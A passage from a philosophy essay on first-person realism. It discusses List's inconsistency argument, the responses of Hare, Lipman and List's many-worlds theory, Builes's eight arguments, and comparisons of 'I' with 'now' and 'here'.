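- One world: there is a single world, which all subjects share.

Two subjects are enough to show the inconsistency. Let X be Ingrid's complete conscious state at this moment and Y be Tomás's. Non-solipsism implies that both people are conscious subjects. First-person realism implies that there is a fact Ingrid would express as "I am in X" and another Tomás would express as "I am in Y". Because X and Y are complete and different, no subject could be in both, so there is no point of view from which both facts hold. If there is only one world, it contains both facts, which contradicts non-fragmentation, the thesis that all the facts in one world can hold together.

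The problem does not arise for "Ingrid is in X" and "Tomás is in Y", because both are true from anyone's point of view. It also does not arise if we say only that "I am in X" is true from one point of view and "I am in Y" is true from another. List replies that these facts about points of view are also third-personal. Anyone who accepts only third-personal facts has already given up first-person realism.

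List thinks that most theories of consciousness give up the idea that some facts are irreducibly first-personal, whether or not their supporters notice. Physicalists and ordinary dualists disagree about which properties exist, but both describe a single world that contains many subjects and is the same for everyone.

Caspar Hare gives up non-solipsism instead. In *On Myself, and Other, Less Important Subjects* (2009), he argues that some experiences are simply present, not merely present *to* somebody. If Hare and another person are both in pain, only Hare's pain is present. The other person can still be in pain in the sense that they react and function as people in pain do. Hare accepts the strange consequence that creatures lived and died for millions of years without any present experiences until he, an unexceptional creature, was born.

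A third option is to let the world contain facts that cannot hold together. Kit Fine described such a "fragmented" reality without endorsing it, and Lipman (2023), in *Subjective Facts about Consciousness*, develops a related view. Lipman compares subjects to times. A sunflower may be straight at one time and bent at another, but when it is straight, it is simply straight. Similarly, some facts hold relative to Ingrid and not to Tomás. Lipman writes @s(p) to mean that p holds relative to subject s. According to List, Lipman leans towards the principle that whatever holds relative to any subject also holds without qualification:

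for any s and p, if @s(p), then p.

With Ingrid in X and Tomás in Y, this principle produces facts that cannot hold together.

List (2022) tentatively prefers to give up the claim that there is only one world. In *The many-worlds theory of consciousness*, each subject has a separate world, represented as a pair ⟨w, p⟩, where w contains all the third-personal facts and p is the subject's entire perspective on them. Ingrid's world and Tomás's have the same w but a different p. Both worlds are equally real, but each is present only to its own subject. List admits that this is counterintuitive. Another problem is that the constancy claim needs one awareness to last through many experiences, whereas the theory multiplies perspectives, and a pair ⟨w, p⟩ does not explain what would make Ingrid's perspective tomorrow the same one as today's.

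### Builes's defence of first-person realism

In *Eight Arguments for First-Person Realism*, Builes uses "first-person realism" more broadly than List does, for any view that one's own perspective has a special place in reality. For Builes, this place is only "subjectively" special. Ingrid's perspective is special from her point of view but not from Tomás's, just as noon is present at noon but not at midnight.

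One of Builes's arguments uses an example about relief. You wake in a hospital and are told that you are one of two patients, David and Bob, who have both forgotten who they are. Bob will have a very painful operation at noon, and David will not. When noon arrives and you feel no pain, you think "Thank goodness I'm David!" You already knew what would happen to each patient, so Builes suggests that you are relieved about a further, first-personal fact.

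Another argument concerns two exactly similar planets in an otherwise empty universe, one of which is about to disappear. The result would be exactly alike whichever planet disappeared, so it is doubtful whether there are two possibilities here. But if you live on one planet and an exact twin lives on the other, there clearly seem to be two, because you die in only one of them. First-person realism can explain how the two possibilities differ, for example by saying that experiences of a special kind continue in one and not in the other.

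We can also explain the reaction in both arguments without a further fact. Lewis's theory already allows the patient to learn which person he is by ascribing a property to himself. That belief matters to him because his fears and plans depend on what he expects to happen to himself. Builes answers that in the planets case there seem to be two ways for the *world* to turn out, not just two properties you might have. There do seem to be two, but our interest in survival could make it seem that way even if there were only one.

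Builes also argues from personal identity. If you learn that someone from your home town will be tortured tomorrow, you want to know whether it will be you. It seems that the answer must be yes or no, and that nobody could change it by using the word "I" differently. But if survival depends on how much of a person's body or psychology continues, there could be borderline cases. On first-person realism, a definite fact about whether the torture will be present could determine the answer.

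This argument could help a defender of constancy, who might say that the same awareness either will or will not be there tomorrow. But we may demand a yes-or-no answer out of fear, not because we know what survival consists in. And even if there is always a definite answer, it need not depend on an unchanging awareness, since, as Builes notes, an immaterial soul could also provide one.

Builes's argument from the unity of consciousness bears more directly on the unity claim. Ingrid's experiences of the cold and the noise seem to belong together, while her experiences and Tomás's seem completely separate. A first-person realist can say that two experiences are unified if both are present from a single point of view. This defines unity, but doctors can't use the definition alone to work out how many points of view a split-brain patient has.

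Another argument is about ethics. Most people care more about their own pain than about other people's, and Builes says this would make sense if their own pain really were special. But people might be justified in giving some priority to their own lives even if their pain isn't a different kind of thing. Parents also care especially about their children without supposing that their children's pain is metaphysically special.

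Critics may find it arbitrary for one perspective to be special. Builes answers that the same objection applies to the views that the present time or the actual world is special, which many people find natural. But this parallel also raises the question of whether the arguments for first-person realism are about consciousness at all.

### "It is now noon" and "I am here"

A complete timetable of the universe could include the time of every meeting but not the fact that it is now noon. Perry's professor could know the whole timetable and still remain in his office because he doesn't realize that his noon meeting is starting. Similarly, a hiker lost on the shore of Gilmore Lake could study a complete map without learning "I am here". Impersonal descriptions leave out these truths in the same way as they leave out "I am Thomas Nagel". But neither noon nor the lakeshore is conscious, so the fact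 that an impersonal description leaves out a truth does not show that the truth is about something conscious.

Suppose a computer on a driverless tram in Oslo has a correct list of where all the city's trams are, but has lost the record of which tram it is on. It cannot use the list to decide when to brake. Engineers would say the computer needs one more piece of information, which they could supply by connecting it to the tram's own sensors. They would not conclude that the tram has experiences or that physics has left out a fact about it.

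List accepts that "it is currently the year 2024" is indexical but not first-personal. List holds that first-personal facts are an especially rich kind of indexical fact because they include what it is like to be the subject. But Lewis's gods and Nagel's description of the world mainly support the poorer kind, since they leave out only *which* god or person one is. Chalmers, whom List quotes, calls the missing indexical fact "thin" compared with the facts about consciousness. To show that physics also leaves out the richer facts, we seem to need the arguments about zombies or seeing red, which List's argument was supposed to avoid.

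Chalmers once thought that indexical facts might be fundamental, but later made them an exception to his view that an ideal reasoner could work out all truths from the fundamental ones. He argued that this exception has an objective explanation, because even in an entirely objective world we should expect truths such as "I am Ingrid" that nobody could work out from an impersonal description.

Builes disagrees. From an impersonal description, an ideal reasoner could work out that many people say "I" and that much of what they say is true, but not that *I* exist. Builes therefore thinks that an objective world gives us no reason to expect any indexical facts. He is right about what the reasoner cannot work out, but the reasoner also could not work out from a complete history of the universe that it is now noon. The question in both cases is whether something is missing from the world or whether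 the reasoner only lacks a position in it from which to use "I" or "now".

A first-person realist can consistently say that something is missing in both cases. Builes is willing to combine first-person realism with the view that the present time is special. One difficulty is that, as List notes, most standard physical theories treat all times alike. Combining the views also makes the argument about perspective in general, because if the fact that it is now noon is fundamental too, then a fact can be fundamental and perspectival without being about consciousness.

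Comparing "I" with "here" makes first-person realism harder to accept. Suppose every place had its own special "here"-facts, so that it is snowing here, at a tram stop in Oslo, and not snowing here, on the quay in Ushuaia. There is no place from which both facts hold, so by List's reasoning either the world is fragmented, or Oslo and Ushuaia are in different worlds, or only one of them is real. Almost everyone would conclude instead that there are no "here"-facts, only facts about the weather in each city. A critic of first-person realism can treat "I" the same way. The realist has to explain why experience makes "I" different, and cannot do so just by pointing out that impersonal descriptions leave "I" out.

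One could use these ideas to argue that the unity claim is true because a single property, presence, settles what all three words refer to. If the cold at the tram stop is the experience that is present, then "I" is Ingrid, "here" is the tram stop and "now" is 7.30. This is simpler than having separate special facts for "I" and "now". But it also fits Hare's account of "I", on which, as Builes explains, the word refers to whoever is aware of the things that are present. Presence would then help to determine what the three words refer to, but they would refer to a woman, a tram stop and a time rather than to a single awareness.
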